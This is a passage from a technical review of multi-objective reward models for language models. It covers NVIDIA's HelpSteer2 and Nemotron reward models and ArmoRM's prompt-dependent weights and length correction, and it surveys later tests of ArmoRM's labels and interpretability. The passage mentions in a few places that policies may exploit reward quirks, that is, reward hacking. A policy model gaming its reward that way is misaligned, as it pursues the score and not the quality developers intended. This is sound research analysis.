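A fixed formula uses the same weights for every request. For a question about the dose of a medicine, most people would give correctness far more weight than the formula does. For a limerick, correctness hardly matters, but it still has the largest weight. If response B were the funnier limerick and response A had fewer factual errors, A would score higher.

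Verbosity causes a different difficulty because the best value is often in the middle. A positive weight always favours the most verbose response and a negative weight the least verbose, so no single weight can favour a middle rating such as 2. Wang and colleagues avoided this with another training method, SteerLM, which teaches a policy to produce responses with requested ratings. They asked for 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 on complexity and verbosity. This target is also fixed, and would poorly suit a request for a detailed lesson plan. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses the HelpSteer2 ratings to define many targets, then tests how well models follow each one.

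HelpSteer2 has no safety criterion either, so a helpful, correct and coherent answer to a harmful request could earn the maximum score of 7.6. Yet the 70-billion-parameter model chose the right response in 92.8% of RewardBench's safety tests. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that people associate helpful responses with safe ones. If so, the helpfulness score also measures some safety, and increasing its weight would give safety more weight too.

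Llama 2's rule adapts to the prompt in one crude way: the safety tag determines which score counts. ArmoRM instead calculates a new set of weights for each prompt.

### NVIDIA's return to a single score

Four months after HelpSteer2, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ratings or preference pairs make better training data. In earlier comparisons, each dataset had its own prompts and responses, so differences in results could have come from the content of the data rather than its format. For this study, the annotators who rated the HelpSteer2 responses had also compared them, on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" with no option for a tie.

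The comparisons contained some additional information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. But after training on the same 70-billion-parameter model, the best versions of the two approaches were almost equal:

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five criteria | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
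| Preference pairs, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Preference pairs, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted pairs | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

The fourth method multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, so a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. Extrapolation, in the last row, moves the model's parameters further in the direction the second stage of training moved them.

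The four extra criteria did not improve the overall score, though the difference was only 0.6 points and the five-criterion model did better on the harder chat questions (85.5% against 84.2%). The researchers still saw practical advantages in using helpfulness alone, because the criteria can no longer conflict and nobody has to choose weights. However, annotators still have to make the trade-off when they rate helpfulness.

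The combined method produced Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. NVIDIA's *New Reward Model Helps Improve LLM Alignment with Human Preferences* emphasises that the model is a fifth the size of the earlier 340-billion-parameter model. Its scores are harder to interpret than those of the ratings-based models, which predict values between 0 and 4. They have no fixed scale, and on RewardBench they ran from −33.50 to 2.65.

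A policy trained against the new reward model with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, rose from 55.7 to 85.0 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Its average response on a separate test grew from 1,729 to 2,200 characters. The policy also did much better on a benchmark that adjusts for length, which suggests the extra text was mostly useful. But a language model judged both benchmarks, and the reward model has no verbosity score that could show whether it encouraged longer answers.

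The same study also trained models to explain in writing which response was better before choosing one. They scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for models trained to give the verdict without an explanation. NVIDIA returned to written reasoning for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), this time using reinforcement learning to train a generative reward model, a large language model that writes out its assessment. The model reads a conversation and two candidate responses, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and gives a helpfulness score for each and a score that ranks the two. NVIDIA's researchers cite evidence that such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and are harder to exploit.

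*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same kind of reward model and compares every pair of responses sampled for a prompt. A group of 16 responses would require 120 comparisons, each with its own written reasoning. A developer can read that reasoning to see which qualities appear in it, but the stated reasons may not be the ones that determined the result. The reasoning also does not provide separate scores for accuracy or coherence that a developer could track across versions.

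*Nemotron-Cascade 2* still uses an explicit rule for length. It adjusts the reward for length and adds a bonus for concise responses, but only if their quality is high enough. This condition should discourage the policy from dropping useful content to save words. It may not stop the policy from dropping expressions of doubt, since Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty that appeared to discourage them.

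## ArmoRM: nineteen named scores and weights that depend on the prompt

HelpSteer2's formula gives correctness the same weight for a limerick as for a question about a medicine. ArmoRM, short for Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model, sets new weights for every prompt and lets a developer see them. Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of Wisconsin–Madison released it in May 2024. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, describe a model that predicts 19 separate scores for each response, and a small network that sets the weight of each score. (Haoxiang Wang led this work, while Zhilin Wang led the HelpSteer2 papers.)

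### A score that is 40% helpfulness and 60% length

Wang and colleagues start with verbosity bias, the tendency of reward models to score longer responses higher. They imagine a reward model that gives a response a high score, 40% because of its helpfulness and 60% because of its length. An ordinary reward model outputs only the total, which hides the bias. A developer who could also see the two parts could spot the bias, and adjustable weights would let them base the score entirely on helpfulness.

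The adjustment can change which answer ranks higher. Suppose the percentages are used as weights, and a concise answer scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.3 on length, while a padded one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.6 on length, the padded answer scores higher overall, 0.78 to 0.54. Putting all the weight on helpfulness reverses the order, so the concise answer leads 0.9 to 0.6.

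In a blog post that preceded the paper, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) call a model of this kind "debuggable". Moving all the weight onto the helpfulness score removes length bias only if that score measures helpfulness alone. If it also rises with length, part of the bias remains.

### Eight datasets and nineteen criteria

Some preference pairs began as ratings. In UltraFeedback, for example, GPT-4 rated each response on several criteria, and developers later converted the ratings into pairs, which no longer show how far apart the ratings were. Wang and colleagues saw no good reason to discard this detail, so they trained ArmoRM on the ratings themselves. They pooled eight datasets with about 585,000 examples in total:

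| Dataset | Examples | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | Safety |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | Prometheus score |
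| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | Judge LM |
| Argilla-Math-Preferences | 2,400 | Instruction following (shared with UltraFeedback) |

HelpSteer is the predecessor of HelpSteer2 and uses the same five criteria.

The datasets use different scales. HelpSteer ratings run from 0 to 4 and UltraFeedback ratings from 1 to 10, while BeaverTails only marks a response as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues converted every scale to a range of 0 to 1, with 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. Their published code implies that a HelpSteer rating is converted to (rating + 0.5) / 5, so ratings of 0 to 4 become 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A common range does not make the scores equivalent. A correctness score of 0.7 corresponds to a human rating of 3 out of 4, while a truthfulness score of 0.7 comes from GPT-4's rating on a different scale.

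Most of the labels are also missing. A HelpSteer response, for example, has ratings for only five of the nineteen criteria. Wang and colleagues compute the loss for each response using only the criteria that have ratings.

Some criteria are near duplicates. Helpfulness appears in both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, and HelpSteer's correctness closely resembles UltraFeedback's truthfulness. The researchers kept these separate because different judges had applied different guidelines. 200 people in the United States rated the responses in HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated those in UltraFeedback. Merging the two helpfulness scores would have hidden any difference between what people and GPT-4 consider helpful.

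However, keeping duplicates makes the weights harder to interpret. A developer who wants to know how much helpfulness counts has to look at the weights on two scores. If those scores nearly always agree, shifting weight from one to the other barely changes the total, so a low weight on one does not mean helpfulness matters little.

Some of the names do not identify a criterion. UltraFeedback's overall score and Argilla's overall quality are ratings in which the judge had already combined several criteria. "Prometheus score" and "Judge LM" only indicate where a rating came from. When ArmoRM puts weight on one of these scores, a developer still cannot tell which quality the model rewarded.

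### One linear layer on a frozen model

As a language model processes text, it builds a list of internal numbers, or features, at each token. ArmoRM takes the features at the last token of the response, written f(x, y) for a prompt x and response y. A linear layer W multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, once per criterion, which gives 19 scores. Training aims to minimise the average of

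‖ Wᵀ f(x, y) − r ‖²

where r is the list of ratings. This is the same squared error as in HelpSteer2's training, added up over the criteria.

Wang and colleagues trained only W, although the paper's formula also allows training to change the language model. They added W to a finished reward model that Dong and other researchers had built from Llama 3 8B, Meta's language model with 8 billion parameters. Dong's team had trained that reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss to give a single overall score. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 features at each token, so W contains about 78,000 numbers, which the researchers could fit without a graphics card.

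Since the features are fixed and each criterion has its own part of W, this amounts to a separate regression for each criterion. The safety score depends only on the examples in BeaverTails, and the five code scores depend only on those in CodeUltraFeedback. ArmoRM computes all 19 scores for every response, so even a poem gets a score for code readability, although nothing in the training data determines what that score should mean.

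The frozen features also limit what the scores can measure. A linear layer can use only what the features already contain, and Dong's team had trained the model on overall preferences, where the annotator's label merges the criteria. If that training made the features worse at distinguishing honest answers from answers that people merely like, ArmoRM's honesty score will be worse at it too. The loss may be small, because the features come from a general language model and probably still contain much that is irrelevant to overall preference. Wang and colleagues did not train the whole model on the ratings for comparison, so their results don't show how much freezing the features hurt the scores.

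### Weights that come from the prompt

To rank responses, ArmoRM has to combine its 19 scores into a single number. Wang and colleagues considered fixed weights too rigid for this, because they wanted safety to count heavily when a prompt could easily lead to an unsafe response and hardly at all when it asks for help with a mathematics problem. They borrowed an idea from mixture-of-experts models, in which a small gating network controls how much each of several specialised components contributes. In ArmoRM, the gating network uses the prompt to set the weight of each score.

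The gating network takes the language model's features at the last token of the prompt. The language model processes text from left to right, so these features don't depend on the response, and the model has to compute them anyway. The gating network has three hidden layers of 1,024 units each and outputs 19 numbers, which a softmax function turns into positive weights that sum to 1.

In a small invented example with three criteria, the network's raw outputs for safety, correctness and helpfulness are 2, 0 and 0.5 on a risky question. Softmax turns them into weights of 0.74, 0.10 and 0.16. On a mathematics problem, raw outputs of 0, 2 and 1 become 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The two sets of weights rank the same pair of score vectors in opposite orders:

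| | Cautious response | Full response |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Correctness | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Helpfulness | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Total with the risky question's weights | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Total with the mathematics problem's weights | 0.46 | 0.77 |

ArmoRM gives all responses to one prompt the same weights, so it cannot raise a bad response's score by shifting weight to the criteria on which that response does well. But within each prompt, the score is still an ordinary weighted sum, so a balanced response that lies in a dent in the Pareto front scores lower than a more extreme one.

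The network also cannot raise the weight on safety because of a danger that first appears in the response. In the earlier wasp nest example, Llama 2's rule catches the advice to burn the nest with petrol because it checks the safety score of the response itself. ArmoRM would rank that advice low only if the question alone led the network to put enough weight on safety.

To train the gating network, Wang and colleagues froze the language model and the linear layer and used preference pairs. If R is the weighted total for a response, the loss for a pair is

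loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (R(chosen) − R(rejected)))) )

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with an extra scaling number β, which starts at 100 and changes during training. (It is unrelated to the β that sets the penalty in policy training.) The scaling is probably necessary because the totals combine scores that mostly lie between 0 and 1, so the gaps between them are small. With a gap of 0.02, the predicted chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred would be 50.5% without β, compared with 88% when β is 100.

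The roughly one million pairs came from ten datasets. UltraFeedback supplied 340,000, a second Prometheus collection 200,000 and Anthropic's HH-RLHF 157,000. The other datasets covered code, mathematics, safety and upvoted answers from the web. Training the network took less than ten minutes on one graphics card.

The network learns to give safety more weight for risky prompts only to the extent that this helps predict which response is labelled as better. A developer can inspect ArmoRM's weights, but nobody chose them. They reproduce the annotators' trade-offs and mistakes. If annotators preferred assertive answers, as in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the network would put more weight on whichever scores rise with an assertive tone.

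### Taking out the credit for length

Most of the 19 scores rise with verbosity, and the gating network has no way to offset this. Its weights are never negative, so a sum of scores that favour length will favour length too. Wang and colleagues therefore correct each score before applying the weights:

corrected score = score − λ · verbosity score

The verbosity score is based on HelpSteer's human ratings. Each criterion has its own λ, which the researchers set so that the corrected score has zero Spearman correlation with the verbosity score across the UltraFeedback data. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they show no overall tendency to agree or disagree.

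With the four invented responses below, a λ of 0.5 achieves this for helpfulness:

| Response | Verbosity | Helpfulness | Corrected helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

Before the correction, the helpfulness ranking nearly matches the verbosity ranking, with a correlation of 0.8, and the wordiest response comes first. After the correction, the correlation is zero and B comes first. D is still second, so the correction has not simply replaced a preference for long responses with one for short ones.

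The subtraction can make a coefficient in the final total negative, even though the network's weights never are. Suppose the network gives helpfulness a weight of 0.6 and correctness 0.4, with a λ of 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.3 for correctness. The total is then

0.6 × (helpfulness − 0.5 × verbosity) + 0.4 × (correctness − 0.3 × verbosity)

which equals

0.6 × helpfulness + 0.4 × correctness − 0.42 × verbosity

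The values of λ are the same for every prompt, so the network can change the size of the penalty only indirectly, by shifting weight between scores with larger and smaller λ. A response to a request for a detailed lesson plan will therefore usually receive some penalty for length, even though the user wants a long answer.

Even if each corrected score has zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, their weighted sum can still rise or fall with verbosity, especially since the weights vary between prompts. The correlation is also calculated across responses to many different prompts, so it could hide a bias between answers to the same prompt, as Lamparth and colleagues found with another length correction. Wang and colleagues do not report how ArmoRM's final score varies with length within a prompt.

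Removing the whole correlation may also go too far, since length is partly a sign of quality.

### One response, score by score

On the model card, a page that accompanies the download, Wang and colleagues work through an example from HelpSteer's validation data, a prompt asking for synonyms for "beautiful". The response is a bare list of nine words that includes "Stunning" twice and the adverbs "Nicely" and "Beautifully".

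To compare ArmoRM's scores with the human ratings, the code converts them back to HelpSteer's scale with the formula rating = 5 × score − 0.5:

| Criterion | ArmoRM's score | Converted to a rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.656 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Correctness | 0.672 | 2.9 | 3 |
| Coherence | 0.797 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Complexity | 0.377 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Verbosity | 0.359 | 1.3 | 2 |

The predictions for helpfulness and correctness are close. The verbosity prediction is furthest off, at 0.7 points too low, and the length correction relies on that score. However, one response is not enough to judge accuracy.

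The code then combines the network's weights with the verbosity correction to get the final coefficient for each criterion. The three largest, ignoring the sign, are

- code complexity: 0.199
- verbosity: −0.109
- instruction following (from UltraFeedback): 0.079

Multiplying each of the 19 scores by its coefficient and adding the results gives the final score:

final score = 0.199 × code complexity − 0.109 × verbosity + 0.079 × instruction following + 16 smaller terms

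The verbosity term, for example, is −0.109 × 0.359, or about −0.039. The code checks that the full sum matches the model's output to within 0.001, so the final score comes entirely from the named scores.

Because the coefficients depend only on the prompt, they also apply to any other answer to it. If another list of synonyms had a verbosity rating one point higher, which is 0.2 on ArmoRM's scale, its total would be 0.022 lower, all else being equal. A code complexity score 0.11 higher would offset this.

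The largest coefficient belongs to code complexity, although the question has nothing to do with code. This can happen because training adjusts the network to predict preferences, regardless of whether a criterion's name suits the prompt. The layer that Wang and colleagues fitted to ratings of code still produces a number for a list of words, and this number may correlate with something people like in such lists, perhaps variety or detail. The score would then be useful here, but a developer who trusted its name would wrongly conclude that ArmoRM rewards complex code in an answer about vocabulary.

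A criterion with a large coefficient can still have little influence on the ranking. If every plausible list of synonyms gets about the same code complexity score, the coefficient of 0.199 adds about the same amount to each total and hardly affects which list ranks highest. To see what decided a comparison, a developer has to multiply each coefficient by the difference between the two responses' scores on that criterion.

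The three largest coefficients also show only part of the weighting. If the network's weights add up to 1, as the design requires, code complexity and instruction following account for about 0.28 of the total, and the remaining 0.72 is spread in small amounts across the other criteria.

### A higher average and a lower Chat score

Wang and colleagues evaluated ArmoRM on RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt has one better and one worse response (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*).

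The table compares ArmoRM with the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its frozen features. The middle column of results comes from an extra experiment in the November 2024 version of Wang and colleagues' paper. They used the same 19 scores and verbosity correction as ArmoRM, but learned one fixed set of weights for all prompts.

| Category | What the better response does | Bradley-Terry model | Fixed weights | ArmoRM |
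|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Answers an ordinary request more fully and correctly | 99.4 | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | Follows a tricky instruction that the other response misses | 65.1 | 62.3 | 76.8 |
| Safety | Refuses a dangerous request or answers a harmless one | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | Gives correct mathematics or code | 86.4 | 92.5 | 97.3 |
| Prior Sets | Matches the label in older preference data | 74.9 | 75.3 | 74.3 |
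| Overall | | 83.6 | 84.9 | 89.0 |

The overall score is a weighted average in which Prior Sets counts half as much as each other category, because Lambert and colleagues considered its data noisy and its tasks poorly defined. Of ArmoRM's overall gain of 5.4 points, Chat Hard contributes 2.6, Reasoning 2.4 and Safety 1.0, while lower scores on Chat and Prior Sets subtract 0.6 and 0.1. The rise in the average from 83.6 to 89.0 hides the fact that ArmoRM became worse at judging ordinary chat, in the same way that a scalar reward hides regressions.

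The Chat category has 358 pairs, so the number of errors rose from about 2 to 11. For most uses, those nine extra errors would matter less than the gain on Chat Hard, where ArmoRM got about 53 more of the 456 pairs right. But the drop in Chat accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance, because even if the two models shared no errors, 11 pairs would have gone from right to wrong and only 2 from wrong to right.

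Wang and colleagues describe the network as roughly on par with fixed weights outside Chat Hard and Reasoning, because the gaps are below 3 points. That is generous for Chat, where accuracy fell 2.5 points from nearly 100%, making errors more than five times as common.

The verbosity correction alone does not explain the fall in the Chat score, even though the better answer to an ordinary request is often the fuller one. The version with fixed weights has the same correction and still scores 99.4. Both the fall and the improvement on Chat Hard appear only with weights that depend on the prompt. On Chat Hard, the fixed weights did slightly worse than the original Bradley-Terry model. Many Chat Hard pairs contain an attractive answer that misses the instruction and a plainer one that follows it. The network may have learned to give less weight to an impressive appearance, which would help on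 those pairs and occasionally hurt on ordinary ones. Tanwar and Atanasova found a more extreme version of this pattern in their harmlessness models. The published averages are not enough to confirm the explanation, but a list of the weights for each Chat prompt could test it.

Training on material very similar to the test may have raised ArmoRM's Reasoning score of 97.3%. Half of the category's weight comes from mathematics pairs from PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions with human labels, and the gating network's training data included 80,000 pairs from the same project. The test pairs were not necessarily among them. This similarity cannot explain ArmoRM's lead over the fixed weights, because Wang and colleagues trained both in the same way.

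ArmoRM scored close to far larger models. By the same average, NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model scored 89.3 and its 70-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model scored 86.3. (The earlier figures of 92.0 and 88.8 for these models leave out Prior Sets, without which ArmoRM scores 90.8.) ArmoRM nearly tied with the largest model overall, but the category scores again differed more, with ArmoRM about 10 points behind on Chat Hard and nearly 4 ahead on Reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge without special training, scored 84.2, and the researchers suggest ArmoRM as a cheaper replacement for it in many labelling jobs.

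### Claims without an experiment

Wang and colleagues present ArmoRM as a way to prevent reward hacking, but they did not train a policy against it. RewardBench uses fixed pairs of responses, so it cannot show whether a policy in training would find answers that exploit the code complexity score or some other quirk. A direct test would be to train one policy with ArmoRM and another with the original Bradley-Terry model, then compare the length and quality of their answers. The researchers also did not test ArmoRM without the verbosity correction, so the correction's effect on accuracy is unknown.

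No experiment in the paper tests the adjustment promised in its opening example by changing a weight and measuring the effect on the ranking. A developer can change a weight by hand, such as by setting the weight for code complexity to zero for prompts without code. But the network learned its weights for all 19 scores together, so removing one score may lower accuracy. Another score that closely resembles the removed one may also still have the same effect on the total.

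The paper lists different limitations: ArmoRM exists in only one size, the evaluation relies on a single benchmark, and the data is almost entirely in English. The researchers also warn that people with bad intentions could study the visible scores to find weaknesses in the model.

The list does not show whether each score measures the quality it is named after. Wang and colleagues do not report how accurately ArmoRM predicts any of its 19 ratings on new responses. Even accurate predictions would show only that the honesty score agrees with GPT-4's honesty ratings, not that it detects dishonest answers. A stronger test would compare two responses that differ in only one quality, such as a truthful answer and the same answer with a false claim added, and check whether the score for that quality changes more than the other 18. Other researchers have since tested ArmoRM's labels and accuracy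 in ways that its creators did not.

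## Tests of ArmoRM's labels, weights and robustness

ArmoRM gives code complexity a large weight for a question about synonyms, which raises the question of whether its other scores match their names. No published study appears to have checked this for all 19 scores, so most of the evidence is indirect.

Other researchers already use ArmoRM's scores to train and evaluate policies. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trains policies on preferences built from pairs of ArmoRM scores, such as honesty, verbosity and safety. It then evaluates them on five ArmoRM scores, including three left out of training to represent new preferences. If a left-out score tends to rise with one used in training, the test is easier than it appears. If the honesty score doesn't track honesty, a policy that raises it may be no more honest.

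### How a weight ends up under the wrong name

Wang and colleagues trained ArmoRM's gating network only to predict preferences. When several scores rise and fall together, the network can use one in place of another.

Suppose that, for answers to one kind of question, the code complexity score always equals the average of the helpfulness and coherence scores. These three sets of weights then give every answer the same total:

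| Helpfulness | Coherence | Code complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

An answer that scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.6 on coherence scores 0.7 on code complexity, and its total is 0.7 under each set of weights. No preference pair can favour one set over another, so the weights the network learns depend on accidents such as its random starting point. A reader could therefore conclude that code complexity doesn't matter or that it is the only criterion that matters, depending on whether they saw the first set or the last.

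ArmoRM's 19 scores are unlikely to overlap this exactly, but they all come from the same features, and several have nearly the same definition. Even close overlap can make the weights unstable. Training the gating network several times from different starting points would be a quick test, since each run takes less than ten minutes. If the weights change a lot while the totals barely change, the individual weights mean little.

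### What comparisons alone can determine

Ratings at least tie each ArmoRM score to a question that a judge answered. A developer who has only comparisons might try to recover the separate criteria from them. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) prove how far this is possible in one extension of the Bradley-Terry model, in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*.

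Their annotator compares two options and has four possible answers, including one for options that conflict, where each is better in some respect. The model gives each answer a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| The first is better | S / 2 |
| The second is better | −S / 2 |
| They are equally good | α |
| They cannot be compared | γ · √d · D + β |

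S is the sum of the differences between the options on the d criteria, and D is the standard deviation of those differences. The numbers α, β and γ describe the annotator's habits, such as how readily they call two options incomparable.

Suppose the first option scores 3 points higher than the second on honesty and the same on safety and style. These differences, (3, 0, 0), have a sum of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Differences of (2, 2, −1) have the same sum and standard deviation, so the probability that the annotator gives each answer would be the same in both cases, even though in the second case the first option is also safer and has worse style.

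The same ambiguity can run through a whole dataset. We could replace the honesty score with

⅔ × honesty − ⅓ × safety + ⅔ × style

and replace the other two with similar mixtures, so that every pair keeps its sum and standard deviation. Geometrically, this is a rotation of the three criteria. Drago and colleagues prove that with three or more criteria, infinitely many rotations and reflections fit the comparisons equally well, however much data there is. With two criteria, the comparisons leave open which is which. They also leave open how strongly the criteria conflict, unless the annotator's sensitivity γ is known. The sum can be recovered in every case.

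Ordinary preference pairs contain even less information because annotators cannot mark two options as incomparable. The label depends only on the sum of the differences across criteria, so differences of (4, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 2) all get the same label.

The proof assumes that each criterion is a linear function of known features and that annotators follow the formula. The theorem applies only indirectly to ArmoRM, whose scores come from ratings. The gating network learns from comparisons, but it weights scores that are already fixed, so overlap between those scores is the more relevant problem. The theorem is a greater concern for methods that claim to discover criteria from comparisons alone. Someone has to name the criteria these methods find, even though another rotation of them would have fitted the data equally well.

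### Reading criteria from frozen features

A rating defines what a score should measure, but the score also depends on what the model's features contain. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) test those features with the MRMBench benchmark in *Probing Preference Representations*. They freeze a reward model, take its features at the end of a response, and train a linear classifier to predict a label such as "helpful" or "unhelpful". If the classifier works on new responses, the features contain information about that criterion.

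MRMBench covers the five HelpSteer criteria and harmlessness, whose labels come from a safety dataset. Each task has roughly 10,000 to 15,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. The easy version has two labels per criterion, and the hard version adds a middle label, such as "partially correct".

ArmoRM's own scores work in much the same way, and Huo and colleagues even tested FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, the reward model that supplies ArmoRM's features:

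| Criterion | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 83.2% | 81.4% |
| Helpfulness | 66.0% | 67.7% |
| Correctness | 69.8% | 44.9% |
| Coherence | 68.8% | 69.0% |
| Complexity | 90.8% | 58.4% |
| Verbosity | 79.5% | 62.9% |
| Average | 76.4% | 64.0% |

The features seem to contain far more information about harm than about correctness. Accuracy on correctness drops to 44.9% with three labels, and ArmoRM's correctness score has to predict a five-level rating. The helpfulness result is also weaker than it sounds. Huo and colleagues put the share of "helpful" labels at about 58%, so a classifier that always answered "helpful" would be right that often.

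Even high accuracy would not show that the features distinguish between the criteria. In HelpSteer2, the successor to this dataset, human ratings of helpfulness and correctness are nearly the same. If they are similarly close here, a classifier for correctness could be accurate by detecting general helpfulness.

Averages on MRMBench can hide a weakness on one criterion. These are results from the easy version for two reward models and the baselines of the same size:

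| Model | Harmlessness | Average of six criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B baseline | 68.6% | 68.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 67.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B baseline | 68.7% | 69.2% |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5% | 74.4% |

RM-Mistral-7B scores 7.7 points higher than its baseline on average but slightly lower on harmlessness. The harmlessness gap is only 13 of the 1,000 test responses, and on the hard version of the test RM-Mistral-7B leads on harmlessness by 79.3% to 72.0%. Huo and colleagues also say their baselines were trained on preference data, so the table doesn't cleanly compare a model before and after such training.

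The drop for RM-Gemma-2B is much larger, from 54.5% on the easy version to 45.5% on the hard one, and its classifier may have learned nothing about harm. The two scores add up to 100%, which would happen if 54.5% of the test responses were harmful and the classifier labeled every response harmful in the easy version and harmless in the hard one.

Some of the high scores may have a similar cause. Five models, ranging from 2 to 8 billion parameters, all score exactly 90.9% on complexity, perhaps because their classifiers give nearly every response the most common label. Accuracy on MRMBench is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common each label is.

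Huo and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's results predict how well a policy trained with it performs. They trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs and used each one to train a policy with PPO. For every criterion, the reward model's accuracy on the hard version correlated with the policy's win rate at above 0.8. But more data probably improved accuracy on several criteria at once, so the correlations don't show that better accuracy on one criterion improves the policy on that criterion in particular.

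In a further experiment, they grouped the features of labelled responses into clusters for each criterion. During PPO they discarded any response whose features were far from every cluster, reasoning that its reward depended on something other than the six criteria. The policy's win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of responses at random. So the features can help flag unreliable rewards. But the distances don't prove which criterion produced a reward, because features can contain information that doesn't affect the score.

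### Tracing the score through the network

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for examining which parts of a reward model produce its score. Nadaf tries it on ArmoRM and on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a model of the same size that gives only one score.

Each model has 32 layers. Every layer has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward component, which processes each token separately. The final features are the original input plus the outputs of these 64 components. Apart from a final rescaling step, a linear score is therefore the sum of a contribution from the input, one from each component and a constant.

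Nadaf used the plain average of ArmoRM's 19 heads, without the gating network. The tests used pairs from RewardBench, grouped under helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. Nadaf found the ten components with the largest contributions for each group, then compared the groups' lists two at a time by dividing the number of components in both lists by the number in at least one.

Any two of Skywork's lists shared nine or ten components (an overlap of 0.82 to 1.00), while any two of ArmoRM's shared six to eight (0.43 to 0.67). Nadaf concludes that ArmoRM uses more specialised components for different criteria.

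This is weak evidence that the named scores are distinct. The groups contain different kinds of prompts, and the analysis used the same average of the heads for every group. The gating network cannot explain the result because Nadaf left it out. ArmoRM's features also come from FsfairX, which is a single-score model. Repeating the analysis on FsfairX with its original score would show whether the 19 heads make any difference.

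Nadaf also tested whether the components with large contributions are the ones that matter. The test runs the model on the preferred response but replaces one component's activations with those from the rejected response, then measures how much the score changes. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of a component's contribution and the size of this effect:

| Criterion | ArmoRM | Skywork |
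|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.282 | −0.445 |
| Correctness | 0.125 | −0.255 |
| Safety | 0.075 | −0.067 |
| Mean | −0.027 | −0.256 |

These correlations would be strongly positive if large contributions identified the important components. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last layer's feed-forward component made the largest contribution (5.60 points), but replacing the first layer's feed-forward component had the largest effect (30.31 points). Every later layer depends on the first, while other components may compensate for a change near the end.

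The two measurements also differ because a contribution reflects only the last token, while the replacement affects tokens throughout the response. Changing the first layer therefore alters much of what the rest of the model processes. Each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, and other pairs could give quite different values.

None of this affects how ArmoRM combines its 19 scores into a total. It is still unclear what in a response made a score such as honesty rise, and a list of large contributions to the total does not show this.

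Nadaf's bias tests used even less data, with one to three pairs per bias. ArmoRM appeared to reward a confident tone and heavy formatting, which Skywork penalised. Both models penalised sycophancy. Extra length barely changed ArmoRM's score, which is the aim of its verbosity correction, but this result comes from three pairs. Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs per bias for reliable conclusions.

The library can also measure how closely the directions of ArmoRM's 19 heads align, which would help identify near duplicates. The paper instead reports similarities for the four groups of pairs.

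### ArmoRM's combined score on other tests

Other studies test only the total score that ArmoRM returns. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models on safety, social bias and moral judgement, and analysed five in detail. ArmoRM was still one of the two most downloaded dedicated reward models in their set in July 2026.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested ArmoRM on 1,183 pairs of responses, each with one safe and one unsafe response. ArmoRM preferred the safe response in 84.8% of pairs, compared with 92.2% for Skywork. ArmoRM's accuracy varied by category, from 76.4% on discrimination to 90.5% in its best category. The same pairs could be used to check whether ArmoRM's separate safety score does better than its total score, but the study did not test the separate scores.

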